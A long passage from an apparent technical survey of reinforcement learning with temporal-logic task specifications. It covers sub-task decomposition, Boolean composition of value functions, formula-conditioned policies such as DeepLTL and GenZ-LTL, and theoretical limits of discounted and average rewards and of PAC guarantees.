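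In exchange for this speed, the method may miss the more reliable of two routes to the same node. It keeps the first route the agent learns that passes the threshold, whereas DiRL would compare the routes' success rates.

### The nearest coffee machine

Policies trained on their own sub-tasks are not optimized for the task as a whole. DiRL adapts each policy to where the previous one ends, but not to the sub-tasks that follow. If the task is to reach q and then p, the policy for reaching q is not rewarded for ending on the side of q closer to p.

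Toro Icarte and colleagues found the same problem in their hierarchical method for reward machines (HRM), which trains a policy for each transition between machine states. A machine that rewards bringing both coffee and mail to the office needs five policies, such as "get coffee before mail" and "get mail when you already have coffee". Each policy receives the machine's own reward plus a bonus when it brings about its transition. All the policies learn from every step the robot takes, through the same kind of replay as in CRM. A top-level policy chooses the next transition based on the robot's position and the machine's state, so the robot can fetch the mail first if it starts at one end of the building and the coffee first if it starts at the other, which DiRL's fixed route does not allow.

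But the top-level policy can only ask for coffee. It has no say in which coffee machine the robot uses. Suppose machine A is 3 steps away and 12 steps from the office, while machine B is 5 steps away and only 4 steps from the office. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a bonus of 1 for getting coffee, the two machines compare as follows:

| | Steps to coffee | Value to the coffee policy | Steps for the whole trip | Return for the whole trip |
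|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 3 | 0.81 | 15 | 0.23 |
| Machine B | 5 | 0.66 | 9 | 0.43 |

The coffee policy learns to go to A, although the trip through B is much shorter. More training doesn't change this, because going to A is the best solution to the sub-task as HRM defines it. A designer could give each coffee machine its own proposition and state in the reward machine, but would have to know beforehand that the choice of machine matters.

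The same short-sightedness explains why HRM completed only about six laps on HalfCheetah, while CRM completed nine. With HRM, the robot ran at full speed to the turning point and overshot it by a few steps before it could stop and turn, whereas with CRM it slowed down before the turn.

In the second HalfCheetah task, where the agent had to pass a line of points, running at full speed was nearly right for every sub-task. HRM reached the end in fewer than 90 steps, while CRM took about 120 in its better runs. HRM was also helped by a bonus at every point. In the office world, HRM again learned faster at first, but CRM overtook it. Splitting a task therefore helps most when the quickest way to finish one sub-task also leaves the agent in a good position for the next.

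### Policies that take the next sub-task into account

*Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) gives an example in which a robot must visit a red ball and then a blue one. A locked door blocks the way to the blue ball, and the key is in the room where the robot starts. The formula does not mention the key, so a policy trained only to reach the red ball leaves it behind, and the robot later has to come back for it.

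One solution has two levels. The upper level predicts how the environment will look after each possible sub-task, chooses the next sub-task, and estimates the return from the rest of the task. The lower level chooses the actions, and its input includes a summary of the remaining sub-tasks. When the robot finishes a sub-task, the lower level's training target is the larger of its own estimate of the future return and the upper level's estimate. A robot that reaches the red ball with the key has a higher expected return than one without it, so training can favour picking up the key on the way.

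Xu and Fekri compared their method with one that trains a separate policy for each sub-goal and one that trains a single policy on the whole formula. Their method generally earned higher returns than the separate policies and learned faster than the single policy. In one of the simpler environments, where the sub-tasks hardly affected each other, the separate policies did best. Looking ahead brought little benefit there, and it requires a larger model that is harder to train.

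*T4NMTD* (Miao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate learner for each kind of sub-task but lets the learners share their estimates. It groups the automaton's transitions by the proposition they depend on, so "get coffee" is one sub-task whether or not the robot already has the mail. The number of sub-tasks is at most twice the number of propositions, however large the automaton grows. The learners train in parallel, and when one completes a transition, it passes the resulting state to the learner that will probably come next, as a starting point for training.

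The remedy for short-sightedness is a change to one term in the learning update. In ordinary training, a sub-task policy learns that nothing of value happens after its sub-task ends. In T4NMTD, when a sub-task with value estimate $\Omega_i$ ends in state $s'$, its training target becomes

$$r + \gamma\, \Omega_j(s', a')$$

where $\Omega_j$ is the estimate of the sub-task $j$ that comes next. In the coffee example, the value of reaching a coffee machine would now include the value of starting the walk to the office from there. Machine B could then win, even though it is farther away. The target is only as good as the next learner's estimate, which means little at the start of training. Miao and colleagues tested the method on coloured balls, HalfCheetah, a racing car and a frozen lake, and report significant improvements over earlier methods.

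### When sub-tasks change in a regular way

A robot arm that moves a tower of eight blocks repeats nearly the same task eight times, picking up each block one position lower and placing it one position higher than the last. DiRL would learn each of these movements from scratch. *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns how the policy should change from one block to the next.

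All eight jobs have the same abstract graph. For each edge, the method trains a neural network $\pi_0$ for the first job and then looks for two lists of numbers, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_0$, that turn the weights for one job into the weights for the next:

$$[\pi_{i+1}] = \kappa_1 \odot [\pi_i] + \kappa_0$$

Here $[\pi_i]$ is the list of weights in the network for job $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a policy for every later job without further training. If the best route changes partway through the series, the method also learns a rule for choosing the route, such as "go through the first room up to job 4, and the second room after that".

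After training on the top four blocks, the arm also moved the bottom four, which no other method in the comparison managed. On two navigation tasks where the starting point moved along a line, the method solved 10 unseen versions of each, while the best alternative solved 3 of one and 1 of the other. On a simpler task, where the start and the goal moved together, an older method with one policy for all versions solved 8, and the new method solved only 4. The older method already knew how the environment works, and a single policy suits a task that always requires the same movement.

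Good policies may not follow such a regular pattern, and errors grow as the rule repeats. If an entry of $\kappa_1$ is 1.1 when it should be 1, the corresponding weight more than doubles after eight steps. Subramanian and colleagues also report that the method works best with few state variables and actions, and that scaling it up remains difficult. Transferring trained policies to formulas with a different structure is a separate problem.

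### Several agents

The memory needed to track a task can grow quickly with the number of agents. If each of three robots can be at any of four stages, a central monitor may need 4³ = 64 states. *DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) gives each robot its own copy of the SPECTRL task monitor, which reduces the total to 3 × 4 = 12. Each robot has one policy for the whole task, so this method divides the work among robots rather than among sub-tasks.

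Their version of the language distinguishes local sub-goals, which each robot reaches in its own time, from global ones, which all the robots must reach together. For example, warehouse robots might work separately and then gather for an inspection. If the formula allows either a local or a global sub-goal and one robot sets off for the global one alone, the group never completes it. To prevent this, the robots wait for each other at such points in the task and take a majority vote on what to do next.

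With three agents, this worked in at least 97 per cent of runs on each of the four two-dimensional navigation tasks. In a StarCraft 2 task, eight units had to retreat from the enemy together and then each move into shooting range, three times over. The distributed version succeeded 87 per cent of the time, while a central SPECTRL controller never succeeded.

The central and distributed versions both failed on a task with six agents and a mixture of local and global sub-goals. The agents succeeded 94 per cent of the time only after Eappen and Jagannathan trained them in small groups first and then merged the groups. On a task with ten agents and only global sub-goals, the central controller succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the distributed version with group training and 72 per cent without it. When all the agents have to move through the stages together, the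 central monitor has few combinations to track, so splitting it up saves very little.

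## Reusing learned skills for new formulas

If the q-then-p robot gets a new task, such as reaching p while staying away from q, DiRL builds a new graph and trains policies for its edges. Researchers have tried two ways of avoiding this retraining. An agent can learn a set of skills and combine their value functions using the rules of logic, or it can learn a single policy that takes both the state and the formula as input. Researchers call it "zero-shot" generalisation when an agent performs a formula it wasn't trained on.

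### Why the minimum of two value functions fails

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that end when the agent chooses one of several goals, such as picking up an object. The tasks share one deterministic environment and have no discounting. They differ only in the reward for ending at each goal, which takes one of two values depending on whether the goal is desired in that task.

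Suppose a robot stands in cell 5 of a corridor. There is a beige square in cell 2, a blue circle in cell 3 and a blue square in cell 11. Each move costs 0.1, picking up a wanted object earns 2, and picking up an unwanted one costs 0.1. The robot has learned "pick up something blue" and "pick up a square", and now has to pick up a blue square. The obvious way to combine the two skills is to take the smaller of their values for each move:

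| Move from cell 5 | Value for "blue" | Value for "square" | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| right | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Taking the minimum sends the robot left, away from the only blue square. It skips the circle in cell 3 because it is not square, then skips the beige square in cell 2 because it is not blue, and keeps moving back and forth between the two cells forever. An ordinary value function stores only the value of the best goal, usually the nearest, so none of these numbers contains information about the blue square.

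### One value for each goal

Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train an extended value function $\bar Q(s, g, a)$, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent is heading for goal $g$. During training, ending at any other goal brings a large penalty, so the agent learns the way to every goal, including those the task does not want. The rules for combining tasks $A$ and $B$ are

$$\bar Q_{A \wedge B} = \min\{\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B\} \qquad \bar Q_{A \vee B} = \max\{\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B\} \qquad \bar Q_{\neg A} = (\bar Q_{\text{all}} + \bar Q_{\text{none}}) - \bar Q_A$$

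where $\bar Q_{\text{all}}$ belongs to the task that wants every goal and $\bar Q_{\text{none}}$ to the task that wants none. The agent applies the rule goal by goal and only then looks for the goal and action with the highest value. From cell 5, the best move towards each object has these values:

| Object | Blue | Square | Blue and square | Blue or square | Not blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle, 2 moves away | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | **1.8** | −0.3 |
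| beige square, 3 moves away | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 | **1.7** |
| blue square, 6 moves away | 1.4 | 1.4 | **1.4** | 1.4 | −0.7 |

The robot now heads for the blue square when the task is "blue and square". Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that these rules give the optimal policy for every Boolean combination, under the assumptions above. In a grid of four rooms with one goal each, they trained an agent on "reach a top room" and "reach a left room", and it could then perform all 16 tasks that the two can express. In a video game with images as input, they trained an agent to collect blue objects and to collect squares. Without more training, it could also do the tasks of collecting blue squares and collecting objects that were blue or square but not both.

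Each entry in the table takes one of two values, depending on whether the object is a goal of the task. The blue circle, for example, is always worth 1.8 or −0.3. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that this holds in general, so the agent needs to learn only two functions, $\bar Q_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar Q_{\text{none}}$. For a new task, a program determines which goals satisfy the formula and copies the matching values. In tests with up to 16 rooms, learning these two functions was faster than training a larger set of base tasks, and the extra base tasks did not improve the final policies.

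Both versions rely on actions having deterministic outcomes. Suppose action $a$ ends at X or Y with equal probability, action $b$ ends at X with probability 0.7 and otherwise at something unwanted, and action $c$ does the same for Y. Action $a$ always succeeds at the task "X or Y". But $b$ is better for X alone and $c$ for Y alone, so the maximum over goals never selects $a$, and the agent fails 30 per cent of the time. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every possible set of wanted goals needs a different action, and with 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had found that composed policies were at or near the optimum even with some randomness. The later tests had similar results for small amounts of randomness, but returns fell further below the optimum as the robot's moves went astray more often, up to half the time.

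### From Boolean tasks to temporal formulas

The Boolean rules cannot express order. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) adds it with a reward machine. In the paper's example, a robot must go to a button and then to a cylinder without ever entering a blue region. Value iteration on the machine gives a value to each transition out of each machine state. The most valuable transition becomes the current goal, and the robot must avoid those with a value of zero. The robot combines its skills to do both and follows the combined skill until the machine changes state.

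A Boolean combination describes only where a skill ends, so "button and not blue" would still let the robot drive through a blue region on its way. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore extend the state with a record of whether the truth value of "in a blue region" has changed since the skill began. The goal then becomes reaching a button with no such change recorded.

They prove that the combined policy completes the task if the environment is deterministic and every condition in the machine can be achieved from every state. The policy may take a longer route than necessary because it picks the best route for one stage at a time, like the robot that went to the nearest coffee machine.

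In the office world, 11 skills trained for 100,000 steps gave near-optimal returns on four tasks without further training. The hardest task was to deliver all the mail, then deliver coffee for as long as anyone was in the office, and then patrol four rooms. Plain Q-learning never learned that task in 400,000 steps. Extra Q-learning on top of the combined skills closed most of the remaining gap to the optimum. In the video game, returns were close to optimal on average, but on tasks such as "collect blue objects or squares, but never blue squares", small errors in the skills added up and some runs failed.

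Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall (*Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*) train two policies for each skill: a direct one and a cautious one that also learns not to cross the boundaries of other labelled regions. The agent follows the direct policy and switches to the cautious one wherever the next step would break the constraint. For "and", they add the values of the two labels. Each label has a single value, so with the numbers from the corridor example, the sums are 3.5 for left and 3.1 for right, and the robot goes the wrong way again.

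### Policies that read the formula

Combining value functions requires a list of goals that the agent can learn to reach one by one. A policy that takes the formula as input can instead learn from randomly generated tasks, in environments whose layout changes from run to run. LTL2Action (Vaezipoor et al., 2021) feeds the formula's syntax tree to a graph neural network. After each step, a program reduces the formula to what still has to be satisfied, as with the coffee formula earlier. The network has to learn what "until" and "eventually" mean, and the method cannot handle tasks that never end.

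*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) handles the temporal operators with a Büchi automaton, which accepts infinite runs that visit an accepting state infinitely often. The method lists every path from the automaton's current state to a loop through an accepting state, then turns each path into a sequence of pairs. Each pair contains the labels that move the automaton along the path and the labels that would take it off. For the coffee task, the sequence is "reach coffee, avoid decorations", then "reach the office, avoid decorations".

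A network turns each set of labels in this sequence into a vector, and a recurrent network combines the vectors into an input for the policy. It reads them from last to first so that the current sub-goal has the most influence. In training, the agent gets random sequences, short ones at first. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for meeting a label it should avoid, which also ends the run.

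When a new formula offers several paths, the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value. For example, suppose the agent may go to either green or yellow but must never touch blue. If blue lies close to green, the agent can choose yellow before it sets off.

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in three environments: LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid of letters; ZoneEnv, where a robot senses coloured zones with a lidar (a laser distance sensor); and FlatWorld, a plane with overlapping regions. The 16 test formulas combined sequences, alternatives and prohibitions. DeepLTL satisfied them in 86 to 100 per cent of runs, compared with 7 to 100 per cent for LTL2Action.

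### How "avoid" reaches the policy

A label that takes the automaton off the chosen path may be harmless. A robot that needs both coffee and mail can pass the mail room on its way to the coffee, which changes the automaton's state but doesn't hinder the task. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding all such labels restricted the policy too much, so DeepLTL avoids only those that lower the estimated value by more than a threshold.

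The opposite problem arises when the automaton permits something that the agent should avoid. In an example from Xu and Fekri, reaching *a* completes the task for a reward of 1, while reaching *b* and then *c* completes it for a reward of 10. An agent heading for *b* may step on *a* by accident and end the task early. Their method therefore also requires the policy to avoid every neighbouring sub-goal during each sub-task.

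With a penalty of −1 for entering a forbidden zone, training can still favour a route that risks entering it. For example, with a discount factor of 0.95, a ten-step route with a 10% chance of entering the zone at step 5 has an expected return of about 0.46, while a twenty-step route that always avoids the zone has a return of 0.36. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) instead treats avoidance as a hard constraint. Its method, GenZ-LTL, trains a second value function to predict the worst violation ahead, and the policy maximises reward while keeping that prediction at or below zero wherever possible.

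GenZ-LTL also simplifies the policy's input. The robot in ZoneEnv has lidar readings for each colour, but only the target and the forbidden zones matter at any moment. A program passes on the readings for the target and merges those for all forbidden zones, keeping the shortest distance in each direction. The policy therefore receives one set of readings for the target and one for the forbidden zones, whatever their colours. This method requires sensors that work in the same way for every proposition.

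### Longer formulas

GenZ-LTL gives the policy only the current sub-goal. The argument for this is that a policy trained on sequences of two or three sub-goals has never seen one of ten, whereas a single sub-goal looks the same wherever it occurs in the task. Guo and colleagues compared it with LTL2Action, DeepLTL and two other methods. GCRL-LTL trains a policy to reach single propositions and searches the automaton for a good order, while RAD-embeddings trains a network in advance to represent whole automata as vectors. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, followed by the percentage that violated it, averaged over four formulas per column:

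| Method | LetterWorld, simpler | LetterWorld, harder | ZoneEnv, simpler | ZoneEnv, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 87 / 3 | 65 / 11 | 88 / 5 | 70 / 9 |
| RAD-embeddings | 90 / 4 | 82 / 7 | 94 / 4 | 70 / 0 |
| DeepLTL | 87 / 0 | 76 / 1 | 91 / 4 | 87 / 3 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 99 / 1 | 98 / 1 |

LTL2Action's success rate on LetterWorld fell from 62 to 24 per cent. Many of the failures in the table are unfinished tasks rather than rule violations. For example, on the harder ZoneEnv formulas, RAD-embeddings broke almost no rules but left 30 per cent of the tasks unfinished.

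DeepLTL scores lower on LetterWorld here than the 97 to 100 per cent that Jackermeier and Abate reported, although the simpler formulas come from their paper. This may be because Guo and colleagues made the trained policies deterministic before testing them. On a grid, a deterministic policy can walk back and forth between two cells until time runs out.

Violations are more common in tasks that never end, which Guo and colleagues ran for ten times the length of a training episode. In two ZoneEnv tasks that required the robot to keep visiting certain colours and never touch another, DeepLTL touched the forbidden colour in 39 and 38 per cent of runs, and GenZ-LTL did so in 7 and 3 per cent. Small risks add up over runs this long, so a 4 per cent chance of a violation per episode length would lead to violations in about a third of runs.

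### Unseen combinations

DeepLTL describes a sub-goal by listing all the labels that satisfy it, and these lists grow quickly when several propositions can be true at once. With four propositions, "a and not c" covers four labels. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces StructLTL, which uses a program to find the shortest Boolean formula for each list. It then builds a vector for that formula from the vectors of its propositions, so what the agent has learned about "a" and "b" can help it with "a and b".

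One test used a simulated warehouse, where a robot carries crates and vases between regions. In one task, the robot had to pick up a crate and not put it down before reaching region B. StructLTL succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 67 per cent, and a version of GenZ-LTL without the merged sensors, which do not suit this environment, in 6 per cent. On another warehouse task, that version of GenZ-LTL did best, with 93 per cent against StructLTL's 80 per cent.

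In another test, the agents trained on combinations of at most two propositions and then had to achieve three at once. Across six tasks, StructLTL succeeded in 77 to 97 per cent of runs, the GenZ-LTL variant in 45 to 77 per cent and DeepLTL in 4 to 78 per cent. StructLTL also outperformed both on chains of up to 12 sub-goals after training on chains of at most two, though its success rate fell as the chains grew. Some decline is unavoidable, since an agent that completes each sub-goal 98 per cent of the time completes 12 in a row 78 per cent of the time.

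### Sub-goals that conflict

An agent cannot always know in advance whether it can reach a sub-goal. GenZ-LTL sets a time limit, based on the longest time a sub-goal took in training, and tries another sub-goal if the limit passes. Switching does not violate the formula, because the agent has respected the prohibitions in the meantime. If no alternatives remain, the method reports failure, even though a different choice earlier might have worked.

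Jackermeier and colleagues built a version of ZoneEnv in which such choices matter. When the robot first enters a purple zone, all the green zones disappear for the rest of the run. An agent that looks only at its current sub-goal has no reason to stay out of purple before it has been to green. On five formulas where this did not matter much, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent of runs, about the same as StructLTL, and usually needed fewer steps. On three that required planning ahead, the results were:

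| Method | Formula 6 | Formula 7 | Formula 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| GenZ-LTL | 49% | 65% | 51% |
| DeepLTL | 88% | 89% | 78% |
| StructLTL | 94% | 94% | 92% |

DeepLTL and StructLTL both give the policy the later sub-goals as well as the current one. StructLTL uses an attention mechanism that adjusts the description of the current sub-goal according to those that follow, with less weight on distant ones. The skill-machine guarantee does not cover this environment, because no skill can reach a green zone that has disappeared.

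## What rewards cannot capture about logical goals

Suppose a robot can try to reach its goal in one step, which works 80 per cent of the time, or take a longer route that always gets there in ten steps. If the task is "eventually reach the goal", the longer route is better because it always succeeds. But with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the short route has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the long one only $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. An agent that maximises expected return therefore takes the short route and fails 20 per cent of the time.

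A higher discount factor fixes this case. The long route has the higher discounted return when $\gamma^{10} > 0.8\,\gamma$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.976. If that route took 100 steps, the threshold would be about 0.998. The right discount factor therefore depends on the environment, which the agent does not know before it starts learning. Potential-based shaping does not help, because it preserves the ranking of policies by discounted return, even when that ranking is wrong for the task.

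### No discounted reward for "eventually"

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can translate logical formulas into rewards in a way that guarantees that every policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. This holds even for the formula "eventually reach b". The programs it considers read the formula, states, actions and labels, and output a reward machine with a discount factor. They cannot use the transition probabilities, which are unknown, so their output has to work for all possible transition probabilities.

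Their proof uses an environment with a single choice. Action $a_1$ leads to b with probability $p_1$ and otherwise to a dead end. Action $a_2$ leads to a waiting room, where the robot stays at each step with probability $p_3$ and otherwise moves on to b. The argument goes as follows:

1. Set $p_1$ and $p_3$ to 1. Then $a_1$ always reaches b and $a_2$ never does, so the reward has to give $a_1$ the higher return, by some margin $\varepsilon$.
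2. Because of discounting, there is a step $t$ after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than half of $\varepsilon$.
3. Lower $p_3$ to just under 1, so that the robot is almost certainly still in the waiting room at step $t$. The return of $a_2$ hardly changes, and $a_1$ still has the higher return.
4. Lower $p_1$ to just under 1 as well. If the change is small enough, $a_1$ keeps its lead.

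But now $a_2$ is certain to reach b, because the robot eventually leaves the waiting room, while $a_1$ sometimes fails. The reward ranks the two actions in the wrong order. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at b and a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the waiting room at each step, $a_2$ has a value of about 0.01, while $a_1$ has a value of 0.59 even if it fails 40 per cent of the time.

The proof does not rely on reward machines having finite memory, so it also rules out discounted rewards that depend on the whole history. A similar proof covers safety formulas such as "never enter O".

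For most tasks, "eventually" is too weak a description of what people want, because they don't want a robot that waits 10,000 steps on average. Putting a deadline in the formula lets anyone who reads it see that speed matters, which is easy to overlook when the preference for speed comes from the discount factor.

### Averages over an infinite run

Discounting causes trouble because late events count for almost nothing. The limit-average reward, which is the average reward per step in the long run, treats all steps alike:

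$$\liminf_{t \to \infty}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\right]$$

Alur and colleagues showed that average reward can capture the goals of reaching a state and staying safe. For "eventually reach b", the reward machine gives a reward of 0 per step until the agent reaches b and 1 per step from then on. A run's average reward is therefore 1 if it reaches b, however late, and 0 if it does not, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the goal. For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until a violation and 0 afterwards.

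Tasks that require something to happen infinitely often are harder to capture with rewards. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its dock (G F dock), and the reward machine gives a reward of 1 at each step the robot is there. One action has a 90 per cent chance of parking it in the dock permanently and a 10 per cent chance of breaking the robot. Another starts an endless patrol that passes the dock every hundredth step. The first action has the higher average reward, 0.9 against 0.01, but it satisfies the task with probability 0.9, whereas the patrol satisfies it with probability 1.

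A reward machine that kept giving a reward for 50 steps after each visit would raise the patrol's average to 0.5, but a longer patrol would lower it again. Alur and colleagues proved that every reward machine that reads only labels has this problem. If the robot stays away from the dock long enough, a finite machine starts to repeat its states. The average reward over that repeating stretch has to be lower than the average at the dock, or the rewards would favour a robot that never comes back. With long enough gaps between visits, the patrol's average falls almost to the average of the repeating stretch.

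### A machine that records transitions

Alur and colleagues left open whether a program could translate every LTL formula into average rewards if it built a separate machine for each environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proved that it can. The result covers all omega-regular goals, those over infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, including every goal described by an LTL formula.

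Rewards without memory cannot capture every logical goal. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, and at each step it can either stay put or drive to the station and back. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once gets the same average reward as a car that never visits, because a single visit does not change the average over infinitely many steps. A machine that counts the visits can give a reward of 1 per step as long as the count is exactly one.

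The general construction needs much more memory. The machine tracks the state of the formula's automaton and records every transition the agent has seen. It uses this record to check whether the agent is in a set of states where it could satisfy the formula by taking one fixed action in each state forever. While the agent keeps to those actions, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step. If the agent deviates, the rewards stop until the agent discovers a new transition.

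The machine must reward only particular actions because an agent can remain in a good region without doing its task. If the task is to visit the first of two rooms infinitely often, the agent might stay in the second. The record may also lack a rare transition that leads out of the region. In an infinite run, the agent will almost surely encounter that transition if it keeps following the same actions, and the machine then corrects itself. The rewards it gave by mistake do not affect the long-run average.

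Le and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability. This is consistent with the result about the dock because their machine reads transitions as well as labels.

The drawback is that the machine can be very large, because it keeps a record of transitions. If the environment and automaton together have 12 states and the agent has 4 actions, there are 12 × 4 × 12 = 576 conceivable transitions and $2^{576}$ conceivable records, about $10^{173}$. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the machine needs no record and is about as small as the automaton.

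Le and colleagues also gave an algorithm for learning from average rewards. It solves a series of discounted problems with increasing accuracy, using a discount factor of $1 - 1/k$ in round $k$. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy it produces is optimal, but the user cannot tell when that round has come.

### What a finite number of tries can show

Users would prefer a guarantee that holds after a known number of steps. The usual one is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the algorithm must find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

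Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "The pole is up now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "eventually reach h" and "always stay up" do not. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas.

Consider two environments that differ only in what two actions do. In the first, action $a_1$ leads to h with probability $p$, and $a_2$ leads to a trap with probability $p$. In the second, the actions are swapped. In both environments, each action leaves the agent where it is with probability $1-p$. The best policy in either environment eventually reaches h with certainty, while an agent that always takes the other action eventually ends up in the trap with certainty.

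The agent cannot tell which environment it is in until it has seen a move to h or to the trap. The probability of seeing at least one such move in $N$ tries is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.0001$ and 1,000 tries, this is about 9.5 per cent. In the other 90.5 per cent of cases, the agent has to guess. Its chance of finding a near-optimal policy is therefore no better than about 55 per cent in at least one of the environments.

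In general, the agent needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

tries. For 90 per cent confidence, that is about 16,100 tries when $p$ is 0.0001 and 1.6 million when $p$ is 0.000001. Whatever number of tries the designer fixes in advance, some value of $p$ makes it too small. Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every formula that no fixed number of steps decides, by building a pair of environments in which satisfying the formula amounts to reaching h.

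They also ran existing algorithms for LTL tasks on this example, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

Discounted rewards avoid the problem because very rare events hardly affect them. Suppose an action keeps the robot safe except for a 0.0001 chance of an accident at each step. Over an infinite run, the probability of "always stay safe" is 0, but an agent that has never seen an accident will estimate it as 1. With a reward of 1 per safe step and a discount factor of 0.99, the same agent will estimate the return as 100, when it is actually about 99. Alur and colleagues used this difference to prove that a translation from safety formulas to discounted rewards cannot guarantee that a policy with a nearly optimal return is nearly optimal for the formula. This is true even if the translation adds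 states to the environment, provided that each step in the new environment takes at most one step in the original.

### Fixed horizons and discounted logics

The simplest way to recover a guarantee is to set a time limit. SPECTRL fits this approach because it evaluates finite runs. Plain LTL is clumsy for this purpose because stating that something holds for 100 steps, for example, takes a formula with 100 terms. Yang and colleagues therefore see shorter notation as an advantage of languages like SPECTRL.

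Which policy is best can depend on the time limit. In the waiting room with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving at each step, the robot gets out within 1,000 steps only 9.5 per cent of the time, but it almost always gets out within 100,000. The risky action $a_1$, with its 60 per cent chance of success, is therefore better under the shorter limit and worse under the longer one. Whoever writes the task has to choose the limit, preferably based on how long the robot will operate.

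Discounted versions of LTL replace the fixed limit with a random one. In the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Eventually reach the goal" then means reaching it before the operator expires. If that probability is 0.1, the short route from the start of this section succeeds 72 per cent of the time and the certain route 35 per cent. These probabilities match their values under the discounted reward because discounting is now part of the formula's meaning.

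A reader who takes the operators literally can still be misled. If "always" expires with probability 0.01 per step, a robot with a 0.0001 chance of an accident at each step satisfies "always stay safe" with probability about 0.99. In ordinary LTL, that probability is 0. For this reason, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, describe the meaning of discounted LTL as significantly different from that of ordinary LTL, and they look for a guarantee that leaves the logic unchanged.

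### Knowing more about the environment

Perez and colleagues obtain a PAC guarantee for ordinary LTL by also assuming that the recurrence time $T$ is known. Under any fixed policy, a run eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of length $T$ has visited every state of such a set twice. The agent can therefore judge a run's infinite behavior from its first $T$ steps.

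The algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a threshold, the algorithm treats the action as certain to succeed, which encourages the agent to try it. Learning stops when the agent has tried every action often enough in every state it can reach within $T$ steps. The number of samples grows only polynomially with $T$ and the size of the environment.

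Users will rarely know $T$, but they may know a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ and there are $|S|$ states, then

$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1 - p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}$$

This bound can be far too large to use. In one test environment, a small grid, the agent must keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. With the automaton included, the environment has 12 states, and its smallest transition probability is 0.2. The true recurrence time at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is 19 steps, while the formula gives about 22 billion.

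Even with the true value of $T$, the theory requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state to guarantee, with 90 per cent confidence, that the satisfaction probability is within 0.3 of the best possible. The program took about 40 minutes on this grid, and every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal. In a second test, far fewer tries were usually enough. The algorithm does much better than its guarantee, but a user who stops early to save time loses that guarantee.

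In 2019, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger used the smallest non-zero transition probability differently, for goals of the form "eventually reach b". Their algorithm runs for a set time and then reports a bound on how far its policy can be from optimal. But Yang and colleagues point out that this bound may be as large as 1, which any policy would satisfy.

### Rewards that become exact near a discount of one

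Many learning methods for omega-regular goals, including DeepLTL, use a Büchi automaton and try to make the agent keep visiting its accepting states. Giving a fixed reward for each of these visits can favour the wrong policy with any discount factor below 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues proposed a different scheme in 2019, in which each visit to an accepting state ends the run with probability $1-\lambda$, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the run ends. A run that keeps visiting accepting states will eventually earn the reward, but one that stops may not.

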